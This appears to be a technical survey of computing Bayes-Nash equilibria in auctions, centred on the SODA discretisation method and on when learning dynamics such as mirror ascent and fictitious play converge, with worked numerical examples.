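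Repeating the round moves both bidders towards bidding half their value. After ten rounds a bidder with value 2 bids 1 with probability 0.90, and a bidder with value 4 bids 2 with probability 0.68. Close to the equilibrium, the best bid at each of these two values earns 1/4 more than the next best, so each round multiplies the ratio of the next best bid's weight to the best bid's by $e^{-1/4}\approx0.78$.

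Bichler and colleagues also tried other ways of shifting the weight:

- The Euclidean version of SODA keeps a running total of the payoffs, multiplied by the step sizes, and moves to the nearest matrix with the right row sums. In the example it would change the row for value 4 from 1/12 in each cell to 0, 0.04 and 0.21. Unlike the entropic rule, it can remove a bid completely in one step.
- Mirror ascent with the same distance adds each round's payoffs to the current matrix, and not to a running total, before moving to the nearest valid matrix.
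- The Frank–Wolfe method moves part of the way towards the current best response. Its first step goes all the way, which in this example lands on the equilibrium at once.
- In fictitious play, the oldest of these methods, each player best-responds to the average of everything the opponents have played so far.

### Utility loss as a linear program

A best response in the approximation game solves a linear program, a problem of maximising a linear function under linear constraints:

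$$\max_{s}\;\sum_{o,b}s(o,b)\,c(o,b)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_b s(o,b)=F(o)\;\text{ for every } o,\qquad s(o,b)\ge0.$$

The utility loss is the maximum utility minus the current matrix's utility. As before, the solution puts all of each row's weight on its best bid. Against the evenly spread matrix, this solution earns $\tfrac14\cdot0+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac53=0.667$. The evenly spread matrix earns 0.278 against itself, so its utility loss is 0.389. The loss falls to 0.245 after one round and 0.025 after ten.

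In their experiments, Bichler and colleagues stopped the computation when every player's loss was below 0.0001 of their payoff, or after 1,000 rounds. Apart from rounding errors, the linear program gives the exact loss in the approximation game. Earlier solvers for continuous auctions had to estimate this loss by simulation, which takes much longer.

### When the matrices stop changing

Bichler and colleagues state two guarantees. One is that if the step sizes add up to infinity, their squares have a finite sum, and the players' matrices converge, then the limit is a Nash equilibrium of the approximation game. They obtain this as a corollary of a 2019 theorem by Panayotis Mertikopoulos and Zhengyuan Zhou on learning in games with continuous action sets.

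For the entropic rule, a short argument shows why it holds:

1. Suppose the limit is not an equilibrium. Then some row of the limit gives positive weight to a bid $b$ although another bid $b'$ earns more, by some amount $d$.
2. Payoff tables change continuously with the matrices. From some round on, $b'$ therefore earns at least $d/2$ more than $b$ in every round.
3. The update multiplies the ratio of the two weights, $s(o,b)/s(o,b')$, by $e^{\eta_t(c(o,b)-c(o,b'))}$, which is now at most $e^{-\eta_t d/2}$.
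4. The step sizes add up to infinity, so the product of these factors tends to zero. The weight on $b$ vanishes, which contradicts step 1.

This argument doesn't require the squared step sizes to have a finite sum. The experiments violate that condition, because they use step sizes $\eta_0t^{-\beta}$ with $\beta$ equal to 0.05 or 0.5, and the sum is finite only if $\beta$ is above 0.5. The condition would matter if the payoffs were noisy estimates, but SODA computes them exactly.

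The abstract states the result for convergence "to a pure strategy", which can mislead because the bids may still be random. In the approximation game, a pure strategy means choosing one matrix with certainty, but that matrix may give several bids positive probability for the same value. In Heymann and Mertikopoulos's test auction, for example, the row for value 1 would spread its weight over the bids between 0 and 1/2, and the corollary would cover convergence to such a matrix.

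The corollary does not guarantee that the matrices converge, and finitely many rounds can't prove that they do. In practice the utility loss is the more useful certificate, since it applies to whatever matrix the algorithm has reached.

### From the grid back to the continuous auction

The other guarantee concerns the grid. Given a matrix, a bidder in the continuous auction can round their value to the nearest grid value and draw a bid from that row. Bichler and colleagues call this the induced strategy. They prove that if the matrices form an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium of the approximation game, the induced strategies form an equilibrium of the continuous auction up to $\varepsilon$ plus an error proportional to the grid spacing. Their proof gives the bound

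$$\varepsilon+L_U\,(4L_t\,\delta_\alpha+3\,\delta_\tau).$$

Here $\delta_\tau$ is the largest distance between a value and its grid value, and $\delta_\alpha$ is the largest distance from a bid to the next grid bid above or below it. The constant $L_U$ bounds how fast utility changes with money, and $L_t$ bounds how fast payments change with bids. Both are 1 in a first-price auction with risk-neutral bidders.

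The proof compares the two games in both directions:

1. Moving from the grid to the continuous auction changes little. The induced strategies produce each combination of grid values and bids with the same probability as the matrices do. Only the values differ, by at most $\delta_\tau$, so expected payoffs differ by at most $L_U\delta_\tau$.
2. A bidder in the continuous auction loses little by using only the grid. Take a strategy that is a best response there, and round its values and bids. If winning at the current bid is profitable, round the bid up, and otherwise round it down. Rounding up may win more auctions, but these are auctions worth winning, give or take the width of a step. The jumps in payoffs therefore do almost no harm, and the bidder loses at most $L_U(4L_t\delta_\alpha+\delta_\tau)$.
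3. On the grid, the rounded best response can beat the matrix by at most $\varepsilon$. Translating payoffs to the grid and back costs $L_U\delta_\tau$ each way, and the sum of all the errors is the bound.

The small auction shows how loose the bound can be. Its equilibrium $(0,1,2)$ induces a rule for values uniform on $[0,4]$, which is to bid 0 below 1, 1 between 1 and 3, and 2 above 3. Against an opponent who follows this rule, the best response is to bid 0 below 4/3, 1 between 4/3 and 10/3, and 2 above 10/3. The rule is therefore suboptimal only for values between 1 and 4/3 and between 3 and 10/3, where a bidder who follows it loses at most 1/8. The ex-ante utility loss is $\tfrac1{96}\approx 0.01$. Since the set of legal bids is already finite, the bound is $3\delta_\tau=3$, which is too large to be useful.

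With 64 evenly spaced points on $[0,1]$ for both values and bids, the bound is still about 0.087, which is about half of a bidder's equilibrium payoff in the uniform two-bidder auction. Bichler and colleagues measured losses of about a thousandth of the payoff in first-price auctions of this kind with risk-averse bidders.

The same example shows that a small utility loss doesn't imply similar bids. The induced rule prescribes a bid of 2 for a quarter of all values, although nobody bids 2 in the exact equilibrium found earlier.

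The theorem also doesn't establish whether the continuous auction has an exact equilibrium. Lebrun's auction has none, although its discretised version has one for every bid step $\delta$. If the bidders play that equilibrium in the continuous auction, bidder 2 can gain by bidding less, but the gain is at most $\delta$. Finer grids therefore give better approximate equilibria of the continuous auction.

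Finally, the theorem assumes the same tie-breaking rule in both games, but most real auctions break ties with a coin toss. This difference is harmless with private values, as long as nobody bids above their value. Replacing the rule that nobody wins a tie with a coin toss can only raise a bidder's payoff. It doesn't change the most they could get by deviating, because bidding slightly more already wins the ties worth winning.

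### Tests against known equilibria

Bichler and colleagues tested the method on auctions whose equilibria economists had already worked out by hand. They used 64-point grids and a laptop processor, and ran each method ten times from random starting matrices. To judge the result in the continuous auction, they sampled about four million sets of observations and computed the relative utility loss and the distance. The relative utility loss is the share of payoff a bidder loses by using the computed strategy instead of the known equilibrium strategy when everyone else plays the equilibrium. The distance is the root mean squared difference between the computed and known bids.

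In the common-value auction, three bidders compete for an object worth the same amount $v$ to all of them. Nobody observes $v$, which is uniform on $[0,1]$. Each bidder's observation is uniform between 0 and $2v$, and the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. In equilibrium a bidder with observation $o$ bids $2o/(2+o)$.

In the affiliated-values auction, each of two bidders observes the sum of a private number and a shared number, each uniform on $[0,1]$. The object is worth the average of the two observations. In the equilibrium of the first-price version, each bidder bids two thirds of their observation.

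The combinatorial auction sells two objects to three bidders. Two local bidders each want a different object, and a global bidder wants only the pair. If the local bidders win, together they must pay at least the global bidder's bid, and a payment rule divides this amount between them. Suppose the local bidders offer 0.8 and 0.6 and the global bidder offers 0.7 for the pair. The local bidders win and owe 0.7 in total. The nearest-zero rule picks the division closest to paying nothing, which is 0.35 each. The nearest-bid rule picks the one closest to their bids, which is 0.45 and 0.25. The nearest-VCG rule picks the one closest to what each would pay in a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, here 0.1 and 0, which gives 0.4 and 0.3. Each local bidder would like the other to pay more, so both shade their bids.

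The table gives average results for two versions of SODA and for an earlier neural network method. In the combinatorial auction, the two local bidders have the same value half the time and independent values otherwise.

| auction | method | runtime | relative utility loss | distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| common value | SODA, entropic | 10–13 min | 0.007 | 0.034 |
| | SODA, Euclidean | 14–16 min | 0.003 | 0.019 |
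| | neural network | 15 min | 0.000 | 0.009 |
| affiliated values | SODA, entropic | 15–16 s | 0.002 | 0.014 |
| | SODA, Euclidean | 11–12 s | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| | neural network | 15 min | 0.002 | 0.018 |
| combinatorial, nearest-zero | SODA, entropic | 10–34 s | 0.001 | 0.022 |
| | SODA, Euclidean | 1–6 s | 0.001 | 0.024 |
| | neural network | 15 min | 0.000 | 0.011 |
| combinatorial, nearest-bid | SODA, entropic | 8–23 s | 0.001 | 0.015 |
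| | SODA, Euclidean | under 2 s | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| | neural network | 15 min | 0.001 | 0.021 |

The common-value auction is slow to solve because it has three bidders and an extra grid for the unknown value. Mirror ascent with Euclidean distance solved it in under ten seconds, with a loss of 0.003 and a distance of 0.018. Fictitious play had a loss of 0.000 but a distance of 0.439, which is large for bids that should lie between 0 and 1. Frank–Wolfe had the same problem to a lesser degree. Bichler and colleagues attribute this to bidders with low observations, whose bids hardly affect payoffs because they rarely win.

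The theorem about grids doesn't apply to any of these auctions, because it covers only auctions of a single object in which each bidder knows their own value. Bidders don't know their own values in the common-value and affiliated-values auctions, and the combinatorial auction sells two objects. For these auctions, the evidence for SODA comes from comparing its results with the known equilibria.

Milgrom and Weber's theorem also does not cover the combinatorial auction when the two local bidders have exactly the same value half the time, because the prior then puts half its probability on the diagonal and has no density. On a 64-point grid the density exists but is very uneven, at 32.5 for equal values and 0.5 for different ones, and SODA still gets close to the equilibrium.

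### The neural-network method

The earlier method is neural pseudogradient ascent, or NPGA, which Bichler, Fichtl and colleagues present in *Learning to Bid*. A neural network maps each observation to a bid, so it is an ordinary pure strategy. Copies of the network play simulated auctions against one another. Payoffs jump when a bid passes a rival's, so the usual way of computing gradients fails. NPGA instead makes small random changes to the network's parameters, measures how average payoffs change, and moves the parameters in the direction that raised them. Averaging over many random changes smooths out the jumps.

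The network needs no grid, which probably explains why it was more accurate in the common-value auction, where its distance from the equilibrium was about half of SODA's best. It was also closer in the combinatorial auction with the nearest-zero rule, but SODA was closer with affiliated values and with the nearest-bid rule. Under the nearest-bid rule, the network's distance varied between runs by as much as its average, while SODA's hardly varied.

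The runtimes in the table are less clear evidence for SODA than they appear. Bichler and colleagues ran the network for a fixed 15 minutes, so it is unclear when it reached its final accuracy. However, the network relies on graphics processors, while SODA ran on a laptop.

Apart from speed, the methods differ mainly in what they can represent and verify. A matrix can represent an equilibrium in which bidders with the same observation randomise, as in Heymann and Mertikopoulos's test auction, but a network that outputs one bid per observation can't. Checking a network's strategies also takes a computationally intensive simulation, whereas the linear program takes almost no time.

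### Auctions without a known solution

Bichler and colleagues then turned to unsolved cases. One was the combinatorial auction in which winners pay their bids, which several countries have used to sell radio spectrum. The Frank–Wolfe version reached a utility loss below 0.0001 on the grid there within 30 seconds. In all-pay auctions, theorists had shown that risk-averse bidders bid less than risk-neutral bidders when their values are low and more when their values are high, but could not say how this affects the seller's revenue. In the computed equilibria, revenue rises with risk aversion, as it does in first-price auctions.

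They also solved Tullock contests, where the chance of winning is proportional to effort raised to a power $r$. For $r=1.5$, nobody had proved that a pure equilibrium exists when values are private. SODA can be run without such a proof because it searches over all distributional strategies, and it found approximate equilibria in under two seconds.

When an auction has many equilibria, SODA selects one of them. For example, in a procurement auction with two suppliers, the buyer may split a contract between them or give it all to one. In one equilibrium the suppliers compete for the whole contract, and in a continuum of others they share it at a high price. SODA always ended near the sharing equilibrium that pays the suppliers most.

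One result there is suspicious. When costs had a truncated normal distribution, the reported utility loss was negative, between −0.06 and −0.08 for SODA. Bichler and colleagues attribute this to computed bids slightly above the equilibrium ones. But an equilibrium strategy is a best response to itself, so no other strategy should earn more against opponents who play the equilibrium. The reference strategy or the evaluation must be somewhat inaccurate.

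### Later solvers

Since 2024, researchers have worked on checking such solutions, on scaling to more bidders, and on algorithms with guaranteed running times.

*Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions* (Pieroth, 2024) gives a way to check whether strategies form an approximate equilibrium of the continuous auction. The method uses samples to estimate the most a bidder could gain by switching to one of a finite set of constructed strategies. Pieroth proves that, under certain conditions, this estimate is close to the most the bidder could gain from any strategy. The result also covers auctions of several objects.

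Learned strategies may have a low utility loss and still differ from the equilibrium. *Reimbursement as a Revenue Instrument in Costly Clock Auctions* (2026) therefore reports both the utility loss and the distance from a reference equilibrium for strategies learned in auctions where staying in costs money. All 150 learned profiles had a utility loss below the chosen threshold. In nine of them, the probability of staying in differed from the reference equilibrium by more than the permitted 0.05, and by as much as 0.12, although no bidder could gain more than 0.00025 by deviating.

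Several recent solvers use fictitious play on matrices. Heymann and Mertikopoulos apply it to first-price auctions with correlated values, treating each pair of a player and a value as a separate agent with its own row. In one test, where a hidden coin toss decides whether two bidders' values both come from $[0,\tfrac23]$ or both from $[\tfrac13,1]$, they found an epsilon-equilibrium with epsilon equal to 0.000012. Epsilon was also small in 20 randomly generated auctions with correlated values. They stress that they have no proof of convergence for all first-price auctions.

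*How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026) uses fictitious play to solve takeover auctions in which bidders pay to learn more about a company before bidding. The bidders' signals are independent given the company's true value, so the game fits into a few small tables with one row for each thing a bidder might know. The solver takes a fraction of a second, and the players' gains from deviating total less than about 0.01.

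In *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026), the bidders are AI models, and each prompt supplies one draw of all their values. The solver uses these draws directly, which preserves any correlation in the data. It looks for both a typical equilibrium and one with low total welfare. If the second has higher welfare than the first, the solver has not converged, and the authors discard that market. In one experiment this removed up to 9% of the markets. The solver starts from truthful bids and mostly lowers them, so it may miss equilibria that this path doesn't reach.

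Existing gradient methods can need a number of rounds that grows with the square of the number of bidders, even in a symmetric auction. In *Learning Bayesian Nash Equilibrium in Auction Games via Approximate Best Response*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) replace sampled gradients with an exact formula and minimise a measure of how far each strategy is from a best response. They prove that near an equilibrium the speed of convergence doesn't depend on the number of bidders. In *Beyond Monotonicity*, Bichler, Lunowa and colleagues (2025) extend SODA's conditional guarantee to the continuous first-price auction, where gradient methods that converge to a uniformly increasing bid function reach the equilibrium.

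Provably fast algorithms exist for narrower classes of auctions. *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Symmetric First-Price Auctions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the first such algorithm for auctions with a finite list of bids and bidders whose values are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. The algorithm searches over a single number $U$, the equilibrium payoff of a bidder with the highest possible value. For each guess of $U$, it works downwards through the bids and places each jump point so that a bidder with that value is indifferent between two neighbouring bids.

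In the auction with values uniform on $[0,4]$ and bids 0, 1 and 2, the correct number is $U=2$:

1. A bidder with value 4 who bids 2 earns $2$ times the probability of winning. To earn 2 they must win for certain, so the opponent must never bid 2. The jump from 1 to 2 is therefore at 4.
2. At value 4, bidding 1 must earn the same 2, so it must win with probability 2/3. If the opponent bids 0 below $x$ and 1 above, a bid of 1 wins with probability $\tfrac12(1+\tfrac x4)$, which gives $x=\tfrac43$.
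3. At value 4/3, bidding 1 earns $\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac23=\tfrac29$, so bidding 0 must win with probability 1/6. It does if the values that bid 0 start exactly at 0.

With a guess of 2.05, the same calculation leaves values below 0.27 without a bid, and with 1.9 the last jump point would have to be negative. Repeatedly halving the interval of possible guesses therefore finds the right one, and the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required. Unlike SODA, this algorithm is proven to always succeed, but it depends on symmetry and independence.

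*Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* starts from Milgrom and Weber's 1982 formula for the equilibrium with continuous bids, rounds it to a step function, and proves that the step function is an approximate equilibrium when bids are restricted to a grid.

These positive results have limits. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues list earlier proofs that computing equilibria of first-price auctions is hard in the worst case if bidders hold different beliefs about the same rival, or if discrete values can be arbitrarily correlated. A simpler obstacle in auctions of many objects is that a bidder may want any of exponentially many bundles, and a SODA matrix needs columns for all the ways of bidding on them.

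Some games of incomplete information can be solved without distributional strategies. *Learning to Strategically Acquire Resources in Competition* (Hossain, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies traders who push up an asset's price as they buy it over time. A trader's payoff is strictly concave in their own purchases, so they always have a unique, non-random best response, even against opponents who randomise. The game has exactly one equilibrium, and the paper shows how to compute it efficiently by searching over ordinary functions.

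## When learning converges, and when it does not

SODA's matrices can only converge to an equilibrium, but nothing so far guarantees that they converge. In many games gradient learning does not. Take matching pennies for a stake of 1, where player 1 wins by matching. Each player has one possible observation, so a distributional strategy is a single row of two probabilities. Let the players choose 1 with probabilities $\tfrac12+x$ and $\tfrac12+y$. Player 1's expected payoff is $4xy$ and player 2's is $-4xy$. If both take a step of size $\eta$ in the direction that raises their own payoff, then

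$$x\to x+4\eta y,\qquad y\to y-4\eta x.$$

The squared distance from the equilibrium, $x^2+y^2$, is multiplied by $1+16\eta^2$ each round, a 4% increase when $\eta=0.05$. The players spiral outwards until one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1, and then keep circling. If the steps shrink quickly enough, the spiral stops growing, but the players still circle.

Learning can converge less reliably in larger games. Bichler and colleagues cite simulations in which play in matrix games was typically chaotic. They also cite a 2003 proof by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell that no learning rule in which players ignore each other's payoffs can reach a Nash equilibrium in every game.

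### Two conditions that would rule out cycles

Let everyone play some profile $s$, and let each player consider switching alone to their part of an equilibrium $s^*$. The sum of their gains is

$$G(s)=\sum_i\big[U_i(s_i^*,s_{-i})-U_i(s_i,s_{-i})\big].$$

The equilibrium is variationally stable if $G(s)$ is positive for every other profile $s$ near $s^*$, and globally so if it is positive for every other profile. Payoffs are linear in a player's own matrix, so $G(s)$ also measures how far the payoff tables $c$, which are the gradients, point towards $s^*$. One gradient step changes the squared distance from $s^*$ as follows:

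$$\|s+\eta c-s^*\|^2=\|s-s^*\|^2-2\eta\,G(s)+\eta^2\|c\|^2.$$

Then moving to the nearest matrix with the right row sums never increases the distance to $s^*$, because $s^*$ has those row sums too. If the squared step sizes have a finite sum, the last term adds a finite total over all rounds, while the middle term keeps reducing the distance. Global variational stability therefore gives convergence from any starting point. In matching pennies, $G$ is zero everywhere, so only the last term remains.

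Monotonicity is a stronger condition. It requires that for any two different profiles $s$ and $s'$,

$$\sum_i\big\langle c_i(s)-c_i(s'),\,s_i-s_i'\big\rangle<0,$$

where the angle brackets mean multiplying two tables cell by cell and adding up. A monotone game has only one equilibrium, and that equilibrium is globally variationally stable.

Auctions on a grid fail both conditions, because bidders do well when they all bid low. Suppose both bidders in the small auction play $(0,0,1)$, where the entries are the bids at values 0, 2 and 4. Bids of 0, 1 and 2 then win with probabilities 3/8, 7/8 and 1, and each bidder earns 1.031 on average. A bidder who switches alone to the equilibrium strategy $(0,1,2)$ earns 0.938, so $G$ is about −0.19. Bichler and colleagues make the same argument for uniform values on a fine grid, where both bidders bid about a quarter of their value.

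The failure does not prevent convergence here. The best response to the low-bidding profile $(0,0,1)$ is $(0,1,1)$, and the best response to that is the equilibrium $(0,1,2)$. Variational stability holds near $(0,1,2)$ because every other bid is strictly worse there.

A finer grid does not help, because the auctions are not monotone even with continuous values and bids. *On the Convergence of Learning Algorithms in Bayesian Auction Games* (2023) shows this for both the first-price and the second-price auction. The first-price auction with uniform values also fails the Minty condition, which requires only that $G$ never be negative. Matching pennies satisfies that condition, and a small change to the algorithm is enough to make it converge there. The extragradient method takes a trial step, computes the gradients at the trial point, and then uses them to move from the original point. In matching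 pennies with $\eta=0.05$, this shrinks the squared distance to equilibrium by about 4% per round. The usual proof that extragradient methods converge does not apply to first-price auctions.

### What average play guarantees

Some guarantees hold even when play never converges. A player's regret is how much higher their average payoff over all rounds would have been if they had played the best fixed action for each observation. Dual averaging and mirror ascent are no-regret methods, meaning that with suitable step sizes a player's regret tends to zero whatever the other players do.

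Suppose we record the observations and bids of every round. If all players use no-regret methods, the joint distribution in this record approaches the set of Bayesian coarse correlated equilibria. These are the distributions $\sigma$ over all players' observations and actions whose marginal on observations is the prior, and which satisfy

$$\mathbb E_\sigma\big[u_i(a;o)\,\big|\,o_i\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb E_\sigma\big[u_i(a_i',a_{-i};o)\,\big|\,o_i\big]$$

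for every player $i$, observation $o_i$ and fixed action $a_i'$. Players may be correlated in the record even though they randomise separately in each round, because their matrices change over time together.

The set can contain outcomes that are far from any Nash equilibrium. Suppose two bidders in a first-price auction both have a known value of 1. In the Nash equilibrium both bid 1 and earn nothing. Now suppose that a random device picks a number $x$, and both bid $x$. Let the probability that $x$ is at most $b$ be

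$$\frac{1}{e\,(1-b)}\quad\text{for } 0\le b\le 1-\tfrac1e.$$

The average price is $1-2/e\approx0.26$, and each bidder wins half the time and earns $1/e\approx0.37$. A bidder who instead commits to a fixed bid $b$ earns at most $(1-b)\cdot\frac{1}{e(1-b)}=\frac1e$, so nobody gains by committing. But a bidder who has been told $x$ could bid slightly more and win every time. The outcome is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, but it violates the obedience condition of a correlated equilibrium.

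Coarse correlated equilibria are still informative in some auctions. According to *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions*, Mete Şeref Ahunbay and Martin Bichler proved that in all-pay auctions with continuous values, the unique Bayes-Nash equilibrium is the only coarse correlated equilibrium. No-regret learning on a fine grid must therefore end up close to it, at least on average. The same is true of first-price auctions if the distribution function of the values is strictly concave, meaning that higher values are always less likely than lower ones. In their experiments with uniform values, the coarse correlated equilibrium farthest from the Bayes-Nash equilibrium gets closer to it as the grid gets finer. When higher values are more likely, it can move away instead.

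### What the grid does to the equilibrium

The grid itself can change what there is to converge to. Let values and bids both be $0,1,\dots,m$, with all values equally likely, and suppose nobody wins a tie. If the opponent bids half their value rounded down, a bid of $b$ beats $2b$ of the possible values, and a bidder with value $k$ earns an amount proportional to

$$2b\,(k-b).$$

This is largest at $b=k/2$. When $k$ is odd, the two nearest whole numbers do equally well, so rounding down is a best response to itself. If the opponent rounds up, a positive bid of $b$ beats only $2b-1$ values, and $(2b-1)(k-b)$ is largest at the whole number nearest to $\tfrac k2+\tfrac14$. That number is $k/2$ rounded up, so rounding up is also a best response to itself. The grid therefore has two symmetric pure equilibria, compared with one in the continuous auction.

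The game has two equilibria, so it is not monotone. Neither equilibrium is even locally variationally stable. A bidder with an odd value in the first equilibrium, or the value 1 in the second, can move some weight to an equally good bid, which changes the profile but leaves $G$ at zero.

With other tie-breaking rules, the pure symmetric equilibrium can disappear. Itzhak Rasooly and Carlos Gavidia-Calderon, cited by Bichler and colleagues, found simple first-price auctions on a grid whose only pure equilibria are asymmetric, and all-pay auctions whose only equilibria are randomised. Each rounded value has positive probability, so the arguments that replace a randomised strategy with a pure one no longer apply. SODA's matrices can represent the remaining randomised strategies, but the algorithm may now have a whole set of possible limits near the continuous equilibrium.

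### A smaller set for gradient ascent

*Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions* examines how large that set is. It studies projected gradient ascent, which is mirror ascent with Euclidean distance, and starts from the fact that this method does more than avoid regret.

Fix an observation, and let $d(a',a)$ be the rate at which a player moves probability from action $a$ to action $a'$. The paper considers only deviations of the form

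$$d(a',a)=Q(a',a)+q(a'),$$

where the matrix $Q$ is symmetric, the rates out of each action balance the rates into the others, and no rate between different actions is negative. Switching to one fixed bid has this form, and so does exchanging two bids, which means making each whenever the other was due. With three or more bids, replacing 0.2 by 0.3 without doing the reverse does not. A semicoarse correlated equilibrium is a joint distribution, with the prior as its marginal on observations, against which no such deviation pays. The recommended action must also tell the player nothing new about the other players' observations.

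Because $Q$ is symmetric, the direction $Qx+q$ is the gradient of $h(x)=\tfrac12x^\top Qx+q^\top x$. Ignoring projection, each learning step moves $x$ along the payoff gradient, which raises $h$ by roughly the step size times the profit from deviating in the direction $Qx+q$. But $h$ is bounded on the set of strategies, so it can't keep rising, and the deviation can't be profitable on average. When step sizes shrink more slowly than $1/t$, the paper proves that every limit of average play is a semicoarse correlated equilibrium.

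The paper then measures the set in auctions with two bidders whose values have distribution function $o^2$ on $[0,1]$, so high values are more likely. In the continuous equilibrium, each bidder offers two thirds of their value. A linear program finds the semicoarse equilibrium farthest from this strategy in mean squared distance between bids. With a grid step of $1/\xi$, the distance falls roughly as $1/(10\xi)$. At $\xi=30$ it is about 0.003, or a typical gap of 0.06 between bids, which is nearly two grid steps.

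This also limits how much play can cycle. The mean squared distance of average play is the average of the distances in the individual rounds, so a learner whose play never converges must still be near the equilibrium in most rounds.

Outside the cases that Ahunbay and Bichler covered, the evidence is numerical and comes from coarse grids. The program has about 45,000 variables at $\xi=20$ and 180,000 at $\xi=30$, where it takes 11 minutes to solve. The set shrinks more slowly when the distribution puts more weight on high values. When both bidders' values are known to be 1, they make the same bid in every correlated equilibrium, and it is one of the three highest possible, but the semicoarse set is much larger. The theorem also assumes exact gradients, whereas bidders who learn from real auctions see only samples.

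### An auction in which fictitious play cycles

Fictitious play, in which players best-respond to the average of past play, converges in two-player zero-sum games. Heymann (2026), in *On the Role of Tie-Breaking Rules in the Convergence of Fictitious Play*, gives a first-price auction in which it fails to converge. Each of two bidders has value 1 with probability 1/3 and value 0 otherwise. The allowed bids are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and a coin toss breaks ties. A bidder with value 0 bids 0, so only the bids at value 1 remain to be determined.

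No single bid works for both bidders at value 1:

- If the opponent bids 0.1, bidding 0.2 wins for certain and earns 0.8, against 0.75 from a bid of 0.1.
- If the opponent bids 0.2, bidding 0.3 earns 0.7, against 0.667 from a bid of 0.2.
- If the opponent bids 0.3, bidding 0.1 earns 0.6, against 0.583 from a bid of 0.3.

In the only symmetric equilibrium, a bidder with value 1 bids 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 with probabilities 4/13, 3/13 and 6/13, and each of these bids earns 42/65, or about 0.646.

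Under fictitious play the best reply goes round the same circle, from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.3 and back. Consider the moments when 0.1 and 0.2 earn the same and the reply is about to switch to 0.2. Let $s$ be 60 times the amount by which these two bids then beat 0.3. Heymann shows that after one more trip round the circle $s$ becomes

$$P(s)=\frac{12s}{9s+2}.$$

At the equilibrium $s=0$. Very close to it, each trip multiplies $s$ by about 6, so the equilibrium repels play. Starting from $s=0.01$, successive trips give about 0.06, 0.27, 0.74 and 1.02, and then $s$ settles at $10/9$. Working backwards from this value gives the average bids at the three turning points of the final cycle:

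| average play at value 1 | bid 0.1 | bid 0.2 | bid 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| equilibrium | 31% | 23% | 46% |
| best reply switches from 0.1 to 0.2 | 44% | 11% | 44% |
| best reply switches from 0.2 to 0.3 | 29% | 43% | 29% |
| best reply switches from 0.3 to 0.1 | 12% | 18% | 71% |

The average changes more slowly as the rounds go on, so each trip around the cycle takes six times as many rounds as the one before. Someone who watched for a limited time could easily mistake the cycle for convergence.

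The bids swing widely, but at every point on the cycle a bidder with value 1 could gain only 0.005 to 0.009 by switching to the best bid. This is about 1% of the payoff, still far above the 0.01% at which SODA stops.

Fictitious play converges if nobody wins ties. The payoff of a bid then depends only on how often the opponent bids strictly less. A bid of 0.1 always earns 0.6. A bid of 0.2 earns more than that exactly when the share of 0.1 is above 1/4, and a bid of 0.3 does exactly when the combined share of 0.1 and 0.2 is above 4/7. When both of these shares are too low, the best reply is 0.1, which raises them. When the share of 0.1 is too high, the best reply is a higher bid, which lowers it. Play therefore settles at shares of 1/4 for 0.1, 9/28 for 0.2 and 3/7 for 0.3. If a coin toss decided ties, the payoff of 0.1 would also depend on its own share, and this adjustment would break down.

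Heymann proves convergence for two symmetric bidders with any finite list of independent values, working upwards from the lowest value in the same way. The proof also requires everyone to bid below their value. Otherwise, if both bidders had value 1/2 and the only bids were 0 and 1, both could bid 1 forever, tie every time and never lose anything.

The limit is an equilibrium of the auction with the changed rule but only an approximate equilibrium of the original. Heymann bounds the possible gain from deviating in the original auction by half the largest product of a bidder's profit margin at some bid and the probability that a rival makes that bid. In the example this bound is 1/3, because rivals bid 0 two thirds of the time. The actual gain at value 1 is only about 0.005, but that is no smaller than the gain at the best points of the cycle. The changed rule is most useful on fine grids,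 where no single bid has much probability.

### How close an auction is to a potential game

In a potential game, there is a function $\phi$ of everyone's actions that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff when only that player switches actions. The prisoner's dilemma is an example. Each time one player switches to improve their own payoff, $\phi$ rises, so play can't return to an earlier combination of actions, and many learning methods converge. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) measures how close a game is to being a potential game.

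They draw a graph with a point for every combination of actions and a line for every switch by one player, labelled with that player's gain. A 2011 theorem by Ozan Candogan and colleagues splits the labels uniquely into two parts. The potential part consists of differences in some function $\phi$, and the harmonic part only circulates. If $D_p$ and $D_h$ are the two parts, potentialness is

$$P=\frac{\|D_p\|}{\|D_p\|+\|D_h\|}.$$

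It is 1 for the prisoner's dilemma and 0 for matching pennies, where the gains lead round the four outcomes in a circle.

In random games with at least one strict equilibrium, where any player who deviates alone does worse, entropic mirror ascent rarely converged when potentialness was below 0.4 and usually converged when it was above 0.6. Games with similar potentialness still differed considerably in how often learning converged. The first-price auction with known values had much higher potentialness than the all-pay auction, which has no pure equilibrium and in which learning did not converge.

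With two bidders and four possible bids, potentialness rose in every auction format tested as the number of possible private values increased. The all-pay auction gained a pure equilibrium with two or four values, and learning converged to it. This fits SODA's success with all-pay auctions, but the games are very small. The calculation treats each complete list of bids, one for each value, as a single action. Four values and four bids therefore give 256 actions, or 35 under the paper's requirement that bids not fall as values rise. The calculation is far out of reach for SODA's usual grid of 64 values and 64 bids.

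I think potentialness mostly predicts whether a strict equilibrium exists. In each auction format, learning converged above the same potentialness score at which a strict equilibrium appeared, though this threshold differed between formats. The paper cites a proof that the learning methods it studies reliably converge only to strict equilibria. A bidder who randomises is indifferent between bids, so a randomised equilibrium is never strict. A matrix can represent a randomised equilibrium, but these methods may still not converge to it.

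### When the prior is only a sample

All these results assume the row sums are known. An analyst who has only a sample of past values must estimate each row sum from the share of the sample in that row. A matrix learned this way has the wrong marginal under the true prior, but dividing each row by its total still gives a usable bidding rule. The remaining question is how much a bidder could gain by departing from that rule when values follow the true prior.

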